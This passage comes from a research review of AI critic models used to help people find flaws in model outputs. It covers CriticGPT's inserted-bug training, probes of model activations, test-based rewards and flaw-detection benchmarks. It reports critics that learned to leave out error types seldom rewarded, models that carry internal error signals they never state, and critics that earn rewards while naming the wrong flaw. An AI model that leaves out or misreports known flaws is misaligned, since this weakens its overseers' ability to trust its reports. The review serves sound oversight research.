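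Yang and Wang later asked four models from one provider to name and explain any defect, which is closer to a critic's job. Three of the models rejected significantly more of the impossible problems, but three also solved fewer of the valid ones. Some of the earlier misses evidently depended on what the prompt asked for, so a developer can catch those flaws by asking for them directly, at the risk of more false alarms.

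### Error signals inside the model

Comparing a model's verdicts with its critiques reveals only knowledge that appears in its output. To find knowledge that doesn't, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations and predicts, for example, whether the text so far contains an error. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found that probes could recover the correct result of a calculation even when the model gave a different answer, and could flag errors with 80% to 90% accuracy.

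In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) put a wrong intermediate result into worked arithmetic problems and let small open models continue. A probe scored a random faulty problem higher than a random clean one more than 98% of the time. But four of the five model versions never expressed doubt in the 258 problems each was given.

Goel and colleagues claim only that the information is present in the models' activations. Their experiment does not show that the models withheld knowledge of the errors. The models were asked to continue the calculation, not to criticise it. The researchers trained the probe on examples they had labelled, so it may detect a signal that the model itself does not use. The probe also did no better than chance at predicting whether the inserted error would make the final answer wrong.

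*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that models act on errors they do not mention. The researchers inserted arithmetic mistakes into open models' written reasoning on school mathematics problems. DeepSeek's R1 models left the mistake uncorrected in their reasoning but gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. They corrected it openly in fewer than 6%. The pattern persisted on new problems that the models could not have memorised. A rater reading the reasoning would find no acknowledgement of the mistake, although something in the model had evidently compensated for it.

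The effect was much weaker for natural errors. The eight-billion-parameter R1 model reached a right answer from wrong reasoning in 1.9% of ordinary school problems. This figure is low partly because the model's reasoning was seldom wrong. When it was, the model recovered about one time in nine. Natural errors also tend to occur on problems that are hard for the model, whereas the researchers inserted mistakes into easy problems too. Even so, the high recovery rates for planted errors are a poor guide to how much information a critic has about flaws in ordinary use.

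In other cases the model does not seem to detect the error. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, asked Google's Gemma 3 27B whether its own answers to trivia questions were correct, and it judged 68% of the wrong ones correct. Activations from just after the answer, before the request to check it, predicted which wrong answers the model would judge correct. This fits a failure to recognise the error at least as well as a failure to report it. The same activations also weakly predicted which wrong answers the model could fix on a second try. Its stated confidence did not predict this, so the model left a little useful information unstated.

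If a model has an internal signal of a flaw, a developer may be able to turn it into a critique. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a "Latent Critic" that uses a model's internal states to detect when the model has invented a plausible value for a missing parameter. The critic named the exact parameter more than 80% of the time. It was much less reliable on unfamiliar data, though still better than an ordinary probe, and most of its remaining errors occurred when the underlying model had no internal signal that anything was missing.

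## What a code critic trained on inserted bugs left out

OpenAI's CriticGPT, the 2024 critic that commented on the file-access function, was a GPT-4 model trained largely on inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues describe in their appendices several kinds of flaw that the critic omitted, failed to expose or never encountered. The model is long out of date, but developers still train critics with inserted bugs and reinforcement learning.

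### How CriticGPT learned what to report

The code came from OpenAI's ordinary rating work. The researchers kept ChatGPT answers in which at least half the lines were Python, and contractors inserted subtle bugs into them. For each bug, the contractor also wrote the comment a reviewer might have written after catching it.

Contractors had access to a critic while inserting bugs. The researchers asked them to check that it missed each new bug in at least one of three sampled critiques. Nobody strictly enforced this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both the research team and critics to find. The researchers updated the critic twice, so contractors designed many of the bugs to get past ChatGPT and many others to get past an early CriticGPT.

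The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one made from the contractor's own description of the bug. For each critique, the contractor recorded whether it included the inserted bug, whether it missed any clear and severe problem, whether it contained nitpicks or invented problems, and how good it was overall. The researchers trained a reward model on the overall rankings and then used it to train the critic, as in ordinary RLHF.

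Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when the code was an ordinary low-rated answer with no recorded bug, but they agreed far more often when they had a description of an inserted bug. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs, according to an automated evaluation with GPT-4, so training on inserted bugs seems to have helped with natural ones too. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the contractors' disagreements about unaltered code had produced a poor reward model.

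### Searching for longer critiques

Reinforcement learning made the critic cautious. To get more comments out of it, the researchers added a search in which a program forces the critic to keep going:

1. The program adds the marker that opens a quotation from the answer, so the critic has to pick a passage and comment on it. It samples four continuations.
2. The reward model scores the four, and the program keeps the best two.
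3. The program removes the end of each surviving critique, adds the opening marker again and samples four continuations of each.
4. It repeats this until it has completed four rounds.

The first round produces four critiques. Each of the other three extends two survivors in four ways and so produces eight. The total is 4 × [2 × 3 + 1] = 28. From these, the program picks the critique with the highest value of

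reward-model score + length bonus × number of quoted passages.

Suppose one critique has two comments and a score of 1.0, while another has five comments and a score of 0.7. With a length bonus of 0.05 per comment, the short critique scores higher, 1.10 to 0.95. With a bonus of 0.2, the long one scores higher, 1.7 to 1.4. A developer can therefore adjust the bonus to favor either recall or fewer false alarms without retraining the critic. The researchers tried four settings, which gave an average of two, three, four and five comments, and used the four-comment setting for most of their results.

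### What CriticGPT achieved

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on natural errors that an earlier rater had caught. Critiques by contractors who had CriticGPT's help beat those by unassisted contractors about 60% of the time. The assisted critiques contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's own, but they were no more comprehensive.

The researchers also ran the critic on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless, most of which were not about code. When the critic flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor re-rated answers rated flawless without seeing critiques, only 6% received similarly poor ratings.

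These percentages come from different samples, since the 24% covers only answers the critic objected to. If it had objected to a quarter of all the answers rated flawless, the confirmed problems would amount to 6% of the total, the same as plain re-rating found. The critic evidently pointed reviewers towards answers that deserved a second look, but we can't conclude from these figures that it found four times as many flaws.

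### Errors that the critic stopped mentioning

Without the search, the reinforcement-trained critic did better relative to ChatGPT prompted to write critiques on inserted bugs than on natural ones. McAleese and colleagues report that it had learned to leave out many types of error that contractors seldom inserted. They do not list the types or give a miss rate for each, so these blind spots are likely but unmeasured.

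This could happen because of how contractors ranked critiques. Suppose a contractor has changed a loop so that it skips the last item. One critique mentions only the loop, while another also says that the program leaves a file open. The contractor already knows the point about the loop is right but would have to investigate the one about the file, and the instructions favoured concise critiques without nitpicks. If contractors hardly ever insert unclosed files, mentioning them will seldom raise a critique's reward and may sometimes lower it.

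The critic could probably still describe some of the errors it left out. CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same checkpoint, and ChatGPT's critiques of natural bugs could be more comprehensive than those of the reinforcement-trained critic. Forcing the critic to continue writing also made its critiques of both natural and inserted bugs more comprehensive.

McAleese and colleagues think, however, that part of the difference arose because ChatGPT had received more training. When they compared CriticGPT with a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount, CriticGPT had higher precision and recall on natural bugs. So training on inserted bugs can raise a critic's overall recall even as the critic stops reporting certain types of error.

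### Wrong programs that critics did not expose

Raters had already found most of the natural bugs in these experiments. One experiment avoided this limit by using a test suite as the answer key. The researchers took difficult programming-competition problems, sampled many solutions from a model, and paired a program that passed the tests with one that failed. Contractors had twenty minutes to pick the passing program and could not run any code.

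Contractors were slightly, but not significantly, more accurate when they saw a critique of each program. This is discouraging for a critic's main purpose, because contractors found many of these pairs hard to judge and no person had selected the errors for being noticeable.

It is also a weak test of what critics could do with more computation. The critic was an early version the size of GPT-4, used without the search, and it wrote only one critique of each program. McAleese and colleagues suspect that computation was imbalanced, since they had sampled many times to get a passing solution but only once to get each critique. They did not study in depth whether giving the critic more computation would have helped.

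### Bugs that are not in one place

The answers in the training data were short, averaging roughly 300 to 400 tokens (words or pieces of words). The critic could not open other files or explore a codebase, and each of its comments referred to a quoted passage. OpenAI acknowledged that the work focused on errors a reviewer can point to in one place. The experiments therefore did not measure what share of bugs the critic catches when those bugs depend on several files or on many separate lines.

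The appendix prints a longer version of the file-access program. This version defines `FileAccessError`, so the missing definition suspected in the shorter printout was not a flaw. If the requested file does not exist, the function prints "File not found." and returns nothing, but the example code at the end still prints "File accessed successfully." CriticGPT commented on the faulty path check, on opening the file only for reading and on printing error details, but not on the contradictory messages. Each line looks reasonable by itself, and a reviewer has to trace the function's return value into the calling code to see the mistake.

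In another printed example, a program meant to encrypt a string passes it to a library function that accepts only bytes, so the program fails on ordinary text in current versions of Python. CriticGPT criticised the choice of library name and an unchecked authentication tag but did not mention this failure. In a third example, it flagged a decryption function for returning bytes instead of text, so the earlier omission may have been chance. Three printed examples are too few to establish a blind spot.

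OpenAI later addressed the lack of context with a newer reviewer that can explore the whole codebase and run code. Trębacz and colleagues describe it as a successor to systems like CriticGPT, which they write was designed for simpler tasks and was not suitable for deployment. Giving GPT-5 access to the codebase and the ability to run code helped it catch more critical issues and raise fewer false alarms, as one would expect if missing information had caused some of the earlier misses.

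### Bugs that a discriminator overlooked

The researchers trained separate discriminators to tell altered code from unaltered code. In the tenth of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught 54% of the inserted bugs.

In the remaining 46% of these cases, both methods failed, so a developer who relied on both would have no warning of the bug. The longer critiques from the search show that critiques also leave out some of what a model could detect. McAleese and colleagues tentatively concluded that training a discriminator was not enough to bring out a model's knowledge.

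### How the choice of bugs affects the results

The three-sample check tends to remove bugs that the critic finds reliably, so recall on the remaining bugs will be lower than recall on everything the contractors tried. If a critic catches a bug with probability p on each attempt, the bug passes the check when at least one of three attempts misses it, which has probability 1 − p³. A bug that the critic catches 95% of the time passes only 14% of the time, while one that it catches half the time passes 88% of the time.

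Selecting bugs that got past ChatGPT also puts ChatGPT at a disadvantage when critics are compared. Because a bug qualifies if ChatGPT misses it in one of three attempts, the check does not separate bugs it consistently misses from those it missed by chance.

More recent experiments confirm that the origin of a bug matters a great deal. Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, gave models the same 127 programming tasks with wrong programs from four sources. The models had to fix the programs rather than criticise them. GPT-5.2 repaired the following shares:

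| Source of the wrong program | Fixed without test output | Fixed with test output |
|---|---|---|
| A person edited a correct program | 67.7% | 67.7% |
| A person edited a model's wrong program | 36.2% | 53.5% |
| A small Qwen model made the error | 19.7% | 44.9% |
| The open model gpt-oss-20b made the error | 17.3% | 50.4% |

A benchmark made only of bugs that people inserted into correct programs would make models look far better at repairing model-written code than they are. Subtler errors in model-written code may not be the only reason for the gap. GPT-5.2 could write a passing program from scratch for 46.5% of the tasks, fewer than it could repair after a person had altered a correct program. The unaltered parts of that program probably showed what the tests expected. CriticGPT's contractors edited ChatGPT's answers instead of known correct programs, so their bugs may have been closer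 to natural ones.

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), a study of code that describes computer hardware, found a smaller gap in reviewing. Twelve models judged real bugs and automatic one-operator changes in the same 42 designs. They missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 automatic ones (1.8%), and rejected about a fifth of the correct designs in both conditions. The automatic changes are simpler than the bugs CriticGPT's contractors inserted, so these rates do not apply directly to CriticGPT.

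Mahmud also found that an error in the test made most of the models appear to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from one code generator. These apparent misses all involved three designs that were logically correct and failed only because of how the simulator handled delays. Using naturally occurring flaws avoids the bias of bugs that people invent, but someone still has to check that they are flaws.

Other evidence suggests that inserted bugs can look realistic. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), eleven people with Python experience tried to tell model-made bugs from real ones and were right only 55% of the time. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) likewise reports no sign that experts could reliably recognise its injected bugs. But a collection of realistic bugs can still contain too many of one type and none of another, and a critic trained on it can learn to leave the absent type out of its critiques.

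### Using test results as the reward

Developers can use software tests instead of contractors' rankings to supply the reward. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a critic commented on a program and a fixed model revised it using the comments. The critic earned a reward if the revised version passed all the tests, so the training needed no human labels.

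On competition problems, 7.9% of programs passed before revision. After revision, 11.8% passed with the trained critic and 8.4% with the untrained one. The trained critic was also better at identifying failed programs. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100, was 45, compared with 34 for the untrained critic.

Most wrong programs still stayed wrong. The revising model corrected about 5% of them after one critique and about 10% after five rounds. The critic may have named the right flaw in some of the remaining 90%, and the revising model may have failed to fix it, so 90% is not the critic's miss rate.

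Xie and colleagues do not break down the misses by type of error, but one of their results suggests that the trained critic reduced some kinds of failure and let through more of another. On a different set of programming problems, the critic raised the share of programs that passed from 30.5% to 33.2%. The share that ran out of time also rose, from 10.5% to 16.6%, so all other failures fell from about 59% to 50%. The researchers attribute the slower programs to more comprehensive solutions.

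A critic trained with test results no longer depends on which bugs contractors think to insert, but it does depend on which bugs the tests trigger. The faulty path check in the file-access function passes the obvious tests, so a critic that mentioned it would get no more reward than one that approved the program. If the suggested change broke something else, the critic would get less.

Several methods reward only the critic's verdict. *Critique-Coder* (2025) gives a reward of 1 when the critic correctly labels a program as right or wrong. *SWE-Critix* (2026) uses a similar reward, based on unit tests, for a model that assesses the work of coding agents. A critic can earn either reward while naming the wrong flaw, as with the first reward for DeepSeek's proof reviewer. *RefCritic* (2025) therefore adds a reward for feedback that leads to a better answer, and *Critique-RL* trains the critic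 in two stages, first to give correct verdicts and then to give useful feedback.

The reward can greatly affect how readily a critic objects. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), a model that solves mathematics problems and criticises its own answers marked 4% of them as wrong after imitation training alone. After reinforcement learning that also rewarded accurate critiques, it marked 21% as wrong, while 29% were actually wrong. Even if all of those objections were correct, the model missed more than a quarter of its wrong answers.

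Two recent methods try to keep a critic's training relevant to the errors it will encounter. *ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, 2026) trains a critic and a coding model together, using test results on the coder's latest programs. As the coder changes, the critic trains on its current mistakes instead of bugs inserted months earlier. In *ExecCritic* (2026), the critic writes a runnable test rather than a comment, and earns a reward when the test separates correct repairs from incorrect ones. A rater can run such a test to confirm a flaw, although a test of one behaviour gives little evidence about the rest of the program.

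### Having models insert the bugs

McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to insert the bugs, hoping they would resemble the errors models make naturally. Later researchers have tried this, but the bugs models insert can be unrealistic too. When *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) used a simple prompt, the bugs were superficial one-line changes, and the solver learned little from them. *BugPilot* (2025) instead asks coding agents to add features to existing software and collects the bugs they introduce by accident. These bugs were harder and more varied than deliberately inserted ones, and models learned more from them.

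The model that inserts errors can also learn to make them harder to catch. In *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), one model alters a step in a mathematical solution, choosing from five preset types of error, and a critic tries to detect the change. Each earns a reward when it beats the other. On a benchmark of model-written solutions in which people had marked the errors, the critic's accuracy rose from 70.8% to 77.7%, so some of what it learned carried over to errors that nobody had inserted.

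But the game leaves out errors that a solver can recover from. Chen and colleagues count an altered step as wrong only if a solver never reaches the right answer from it but does so at least 75% of the time from the original step. The critic may have been trained on some recoverable errors beforehand, in the human-labelled steps. A rater who wants every step to be sound might still need to know about these errors.

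The most direct evidence that training bugs determine which errors a model learns to handle comes from research on bug repair. Choi and colleagues trained one small model both to insert bugs and to fix them. They rewarded it for inserting bugs that it could fix in some attempts but not all. Its performance on realistic bugs improved at first and then declined, most strongly on bugs that people had made. Meanwhile, the bugs it inserted gradually became difficult but unnatural.

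The researchers then collected 900 reference bugs, rewarded the inserter for producing bugs that resembled them, and mixed the references into the fixer's training. When all the references were human-made, the model fixed 67.5% of human-made bugs and 11.0% of bugs from gpt-oss-20b. When the references came from all four sources, it fixed 65.0% and 21.3%.

They also report the share of bugs fixed by type:

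| Type of bug | Before training | Self-made bugs only | With reference bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty logic | 14% | 16% | 21% |
| Wrong value | 37% | 37% | 36% |
| Missing edge case | 5% | 9% | 12% |
| Misuse of a library | 20% | 18% | 29% |
| Other | 33% | 44% | 38% |

The improvement varied widely by type of bug. Neither method helped with wrong values, and self-made bugs alone did not help with misused libraries. Differences of a few points may be noise. The model also received test output and had to repair the program, so a critic working from the code alone could show a different pattern.

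Matching the training errors to natural ones may not be enough either. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that artificial errors in multiplication problems covered nearly all the types of mistake the models made naturally, yet training on them did not teach the models to correct their own work. Self-correction is a different task from criticising someone else's answer, but the result counts against assuming that a critic will find every type of error it was trained on.

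Researchers need to track individual flaws before and after teaching a critic to learn which misses a method removes. *VeriPhy* (2026) does this for a critic of AI-generated video, using written lessons in the prompt instead of further training. The critic found 340 of 502 flaws before the lessons and 375 with all 33. It found 62 flaws that it had previously missed, but missed 27 that it had previously found. Between 8 lessons and 33, it found 36 new flaws and missed 36 it had found with 8, so its recall stayed the same while some of the flaws it missed changed. Repeated runs with the same lessons would show how many of those 72 changes were due to chance.

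## Tests with deliberately planted flaws

Researchers plant flaws to test critique models as well as to train them. They take a sound text, change one thing in it, and see whether the model notices. The number of flaws the model misses can vary greatly depending on how they ask the question.

### Altered designs for machine-learning experiments

*Tampered ML* uses plans for machine-learning experiments. The researchers started from 981 papers that three leading conferences had selected for talks or as highlights. Language models did most of the construction. A model extracted the details of one experiment and wrote them up as a proposal, then planned a flaw and edited the proposal to include it. The median proposal was about 1,050 words, and the median edit changed 2% of the text, or about twenty words. Further model checks removed unsuitable pairs of original and edited proposals, such as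 those where the edit didn't change what an experimenter would do or where a reader couldn't recognise the flaw without looking up the paper.

In a practice example for human reviewers, one of the two designs tunes its settings on the test set, so the final score overstates how well the method works. The example also mentions "established best practices", which sounds rigorous but makes no difference.

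That flaw is a form of data leakage, which accounts for only 2.8% of the 1,858 pairs. In 20.5%, a second factor changes along with the condition being tested, so it is unclear which one produced the result. In 7.8%, the experiment relies on a theorem or formal guarantee whose conditions no longer hold. Other altered designs use a metric that does not match the claim, tune one method more than the other, or leave out the situation where the mechanism being tested would be useful. The remaining two kinds are degenerate comparisons and circular evaluations, in which the design largely determines the result.

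A model reads both designs, chooses the more methodologically sound one, and then does the same with the designs in the opposite order. It gets credit only if it chooses the original both times, so guessing would score 25%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Claude Fable 5 declined to answer some pairs and scored 79.6% on the rest, or 73.5% if the declined pairs count as errors. Stronger models did better than weaker ones on all eight kinds of flaw, although the pattern was less consistent among the best models. This is evidence against any of the eight being a blind spot that persists as models improve.

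### The order in which a model reads the designs

Claude Opus 4.6 chose the original in about 66% of single presentations but in both orders for only 43% of pairs, so it was right in exactly one order for nearly half of the pairs. The researchers asked each question only once per order, so random variation between replies explains some of this. But random variation would not favour either position, and when a model was right in only one order, the original usually came first. The researchers have no clear explanation, but they suspect that reading the flawed design first affects how the model judges the original.

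These half-successes were seldom lucky guesses. Claude Opus 4.7 compared the reasons given for each correct choice with the record of the planted flaw. In 92% of its 871 half-successes, Opus 4.6 identified the altered element and correctly explained why it was a flaw. The figure across all the models checked was 85.5%. A model could therefore describe the flaw when it read the designs in one order and still prefer the flawed design in the other order, which is good evidence that it has knowledge it does not always apply.

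Even when they answered correctly in both orders, several models reported lower confidence and produced longer reasoning when the original came second.

A developer who uses a model to compare two answers can present them in both orders and set aside the pairs on which the verdicts disagree. With Opus 4.6, this would exclude nearly half of the pairs. The model would be correct on about 80% of the rest, compared with 66% for a single reading of every pair. This check would not detect errors that the model makes in both orders.

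### Reasons for choosing the flawed design

The researchers also read the reasoning the models gave for choosing altered designs. In one case, the altered design's captions gave the system under test information it should not have had. The model identified this as a "minor supervision leak" but still chose the altered design, because it disclosed the leak while the original left the procedure unspecified. The model treated the added detail as rigour and the disclosure as a reason to accept the leak.

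In another case, on reinforcement learning from images, a model treated the altered design's use of common practice as important for soundness and criticised the original as less standard and unnecessarily difficult. Models also repeated the altered design's own justification for the edit as if it were evidence. One claimed to remember the published paper, misquoted it, and chose the altered design because it matched the misquotation.

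The model contradicted itself most clearly about a design that left certain failures out of a win rate. It wrote that the exclusion "raises a red flag" when the original came first, but praised the exclusion for isolating the interaction under study when the original came second.

In many of these cases the model named the relevant problem but gave it too little weight. Raters may still recognise the decisive objection if the developer shows them the model's full list, but not if they see only its verdict.

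Hints recovered many of the misses. The researchers tried several on 896 pairs that at least one of three strong models had failed. Telling Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that one design contained a flaw improved their scores, and also naming the kind of flaw produced the largest further gain. Reviewing the two designs separately, with the objections sorted by severity, helped too, even though it did not reveal that either design had been altered. In ordinary use, nobody can give a critic a truthful hint about a flaw they don't know about, but a developer could ask about each kind of flaw in turn, at the risk of more false alarms.

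More computation helped every model with adjustable reasoning effort, though the gains were smaller at higher settings. The extra computation did not make up for a weaker model, since Opus 5 at its lowest setting matched or beat most other models at their best.

### How large the shortfall is

Opus 5 failed 22% of the pairs, but this does not mean that it misses 22% of the flaws in experiment designs.

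Some pairs contain no clear flaw. Reviewers with graduate-level training in machine learning checked 210 pairs and accepted 166 as valid. They called 17 invalid and 27 ambiguous, usually because they agreed that the edit changed the method but not that it made the experiment clearly worse. The sample overrepresented hard pairs. After correcting for this, the researchers estimate that 86% of the full set is valid, plus or minus about five percentage points.

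Opus 5 failed about 22 of every 100 pairs, and about 14 of every 100 were not clearly valid. If all 14 were among its failures, it failed 8 of the 86 clearly valid pairs, or about 9%. If it failed both kinds of pairs at the same rate, it failed about 22% of the clearly valid ones.

The reviews allow a closer estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, because the researchers grouped the pairs by how many of these three models had solved them:

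| Models that solved the pair | Pairs in the full set | Share of reviewed pairs judged valid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 290 | 66% |
| One | 229 | 74% |
| Two | 376 | 94% |
| All three | 963 | 93% |

The three models solved an average of 69% of all pairs. If the reviewed pairs are typical of their groups, removing the pairs with no clear flaw raises the average to about 74%, and only about a quarter of the failures were on those pairs. If the same proportion holds for Opus 5, it still failed about 19% of the valid pairs.

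Nobody can calculate from the published figures how much removing the easy pairs affected the scores. The researchers dropped pairs that a panel of models had solved in both orders, so the remaining set is harder than the one the method produced. If they dropped as many pairs as they kept, and Opus 5 would have solved 98% of the dropped ones, its score on the whole collection would be 88%. The selection also puts the models on the panel at a disadvantage, because it removes pairs they had solved.

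However, the test also gives models help that a critic seldom has. A critic usually reads one answer, without a nearly identical sound version beside it to draw attention to the twenty words that matter. The researchers therefore also had models score each design separately from 0 to 100, three times, and counted a pair as correct if the original had the higher average. Guessing would score 50%. Opus 5 scored highest, at 68.8%, and every model scored 4 to 19 points lower than when it compared the two designs directly. Even this measure can overstate how useful a model would be as a critic, because a model that gives the original 72 and the flawed design 71 counts as correct, though neither score would alert a rater to the flaw. It can also understate a model's usefulness, since a critic asked to list problems might mention the planted flaw in a design it would score highly.

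The human reviewers also found these flaws difficult. With the differences highlighted, but before learning which design contained the edit, they chose the original in 59% of the 210 pairs. They chose it in 51% of the pairs that all three strong models had failed and in 66% of those that all three had solved. The researchers warn against treating these figures as a measure of human ability, because they chose many pairs for being hard and the first choice was only meant to get reviewers thinking. Doubtful pairs also explain some of the gap between 51% and 66%. Still, the gap fits the expectation that people and models struggle with some of the same flaws.

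*Tampered ML* is poorly suited to finding blind spots that all current models share. A model planned each flaw, and a model then had to confirm that the flaw was recognisable from the text, so a flaw that no current model understands would be unlikely to get into the test. The failures the test records are mostly failures in weighing and applying knowledge.

### What a narrow instruction leaves out

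The wording of a request can determine whether a model mentions a problem. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested this with 64 short radiology descriptions. Each included a lung nodule that the model was asked to assess and a dangerous finding that it was not asked about, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. The term "inattentional gap" refers to a well-known experiment in which people counting basketball passes fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit.

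Every model received each description with each of three instructions. One asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, another told the model to report only the nodule, and the third asked for all clinically significant findings. Two of the tested models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, also judged whether each reply mentioned the dangerous finding. Haiku's rates stayed the same when only GPT-4o mini judged its replies.

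| Model | Detailed work-up of the nodule | Only the nodule | All significant findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 0% | about 100% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 0% | about 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 0% | about 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | 0% | about 100% |

The last column shows that the models could report the finding, so the low figures are not due to a lack of knowledge. In a smaller test with 24 descriptions, GPT-5 never mentioned the finding in its usable replies to either of the narrower instructions, though only nine usable comparisons remained for the detailed work-up. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it at most 9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8, by contrast, reported it in 83% to 96% of cases, including 96% when the instruction forbade mentioning other findings or safety concerns.

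The effect also appeared with images. Shin placed a yellow star or a faint disc on chest images and asked models either to count pairs of ribs or to describe everything they saw. When asked to count, GPT-4o never mentioned the star, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned it 54% of the time. When asked for a full description, each of the four models mentioned it 79% to 96% of the time.

One could object that a model told to report only the nodule was following its instructions. Shin replies that instructions cause the human effect too, since viewers miss the gorilla because someone told them to count passes. The objection is strong for the column of zeros and weaker for the detailed work-up, which did not forbid anything. The distinction matters little to a rater, because the problem goes unreported either way, but a developer can correct this kind of miss by changing the request.

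Reply length may be part of the cause. When Shin asked a single question about the nodule, replies averaged 189 characters and almost never included the dangerous finding. When Shin asked three questions, replies averaged 1,046 characters and Haiku mentioned the finding 88% of the time, though the OpenAI models still left it out. If critics behave the same way, a critic asked for a one-line critique or for "the main problem" could omit serious flaws that it would include in a longer critique.

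Shin used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a critic of GPT-4o mini's reports, none of which mentioned the dangerous finding in the original description. Shin gave the critic both texts and asked it to flag any critical finding that the report had omitted. It caught all 24 omissions. On 24 matched descriptions with no such finding, it raised three false alarms, none of which invented an acute condition. This is encouraging, but the task was easy for a critic because the short description stated the missing finding and the instruction told it to look for exactly that kind of omission. Noticing that a research plan lacks a control group is harder, because no passage in the plan mentions the missing control.

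*AbsenceBench* is closer to a pure test of whether models notice what is missing. As Shin describes it, parts of a text are deleted and models are asked about the deletions. It therefore measures whether a model can detect an omission when asked, whereas the radiology test measures whether a model will mention something present without being asked. A critic needs both abilities to catch omissions in ordinary use.

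Narrow instructions had opposite effects in the two studies. Naming the kind of flaw helped models find altered experiment designs, while restricting the task to the nodule made them leave out the collapsed lung. The results are compatible because a narrow request helps models find flaws within its scope but makes them less likely to report others. They suggest giving a critic several narrow checks and at least one open request for any other flaws, in separate runs so that the narrow checks do not limit the open request. Neither study tested this combination.

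### Recognising that an answer is flawed and naming the flaw

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains five sets of long answers in which experts have marked the errors. The subjects include medicine, law, science, programming and Lojban, an artificial language. Some of the flaws were planted. For a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4 drafted misleading solutions, and experts, most of them with doctorates, revised the majority to make the errors subtler. Other flaws arose naturally, such as GPT-4's mistakes on medical exam questions.

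The researchers asked five models from 2024 and early 2025 whether each answer was flawed and, if so, what the error was. One of the five, a Claude model, then compared each stated error with the expert's note. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but clearly worse at naming the error. A test that counted only verdicts would have rated the three about equally. These models are out of date, but the more recent results on mathematical proofs show a similar gap.

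Having a correct version for comparison helped here too. When a model saw the correct solution alongside the flawed one, it found the same first error as the experts in 74% of the science solutions and 93% of a set drawn mostly from mathematics and related subjects. Recchia and colleagues conclude that the tested models, which saw only one solution, missed errors they could have found if they had also seen the correct one.

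Human experts identified 87% of the errors in arguments about Lojban grammar, and every model identified far fewer. The most likely cause is that the models lacked knowledge of the language, since very few people write in it.

The hardest cases were explanations that reached the right conclusion for the wrong reasons. GPT-4 had explained why certain programs were right or wrong, and annotators found problems in 323 of the 648 explanations whose verdict was correct. Models and human experts both scored much lower when they had to identify the fault in such an explanation. The experts' answers matched the reference in only 26% of these cases, compared with 60% when the verdict was wrong.

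Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that part of that drop may come from disagreement about which fault in a loose explanation matters most. But they also read the common failures and found that both models and annotators often overlooked subtle errors when the conclusion was correct. This is plausibly a blind spot that critics share with raters. It would do little harm if the rater only needed to know whether the conclusion was correct, but more if a developer wanted to reward sound reasoning.

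### Expert judgments instead of planted flaws

Planted flaws differ from the weaknesses that make researchers doubt real proposals. Those weaknesses often occur together and are open to dispute. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 1,099 proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, with labels based on the conference reviewers' soundness scores. The weaknesses are natural, but the labels omit any flaw that the reviewers overlooked.

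Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, put more effort into the labels but had far fewer items. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research, in response to questions based mostly on real proposals by people. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals. Four of them judged each proposal separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

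At first, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of colleagues outside the pair 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only judgments made with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale and limited how often any proposal could appear. They estimate that another expert would agree with the label 77% of the time on the 92 remaining pairs. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, the figure was 83%.

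Fable 5 agreed with the labels 60% of the time. The other models scored about 41% or higher, and nearly all of them were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the ranking of models means little.

Here too, reversing the order of the proposals changed a model's stated probability that a given proposal was better, by up to 25 percentage points. Models with larger changes tended to score lower overall.

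Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although their instructions told them not to. This was the apparent reason for 42% of their choices between proposals written for the same question, and for 5% of their choices between proposals written for different ones. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy on the 18 same-question pairs by 17 points. Fable 5 agreed with the experts on 69% of the other 74 pairs, which implies that it agreed on only about a quarter of the 18, if both figures come from the same runs. Guessing would be right about half the time, so this low rate suggests that the model consistently preferred what the experts marked down, although 18 pairs are too few to be sure.

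A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither side had enough resources to reach a considered opinion. The procedure gives this some support, since the researchers had only ninety minutes for fifteen proposals before the discussion, or six minutes each. Their scores are therefore closer to first impressions than to a careful search for flaws, and a model that found a real weakness they had overlooked would lose credit for it.

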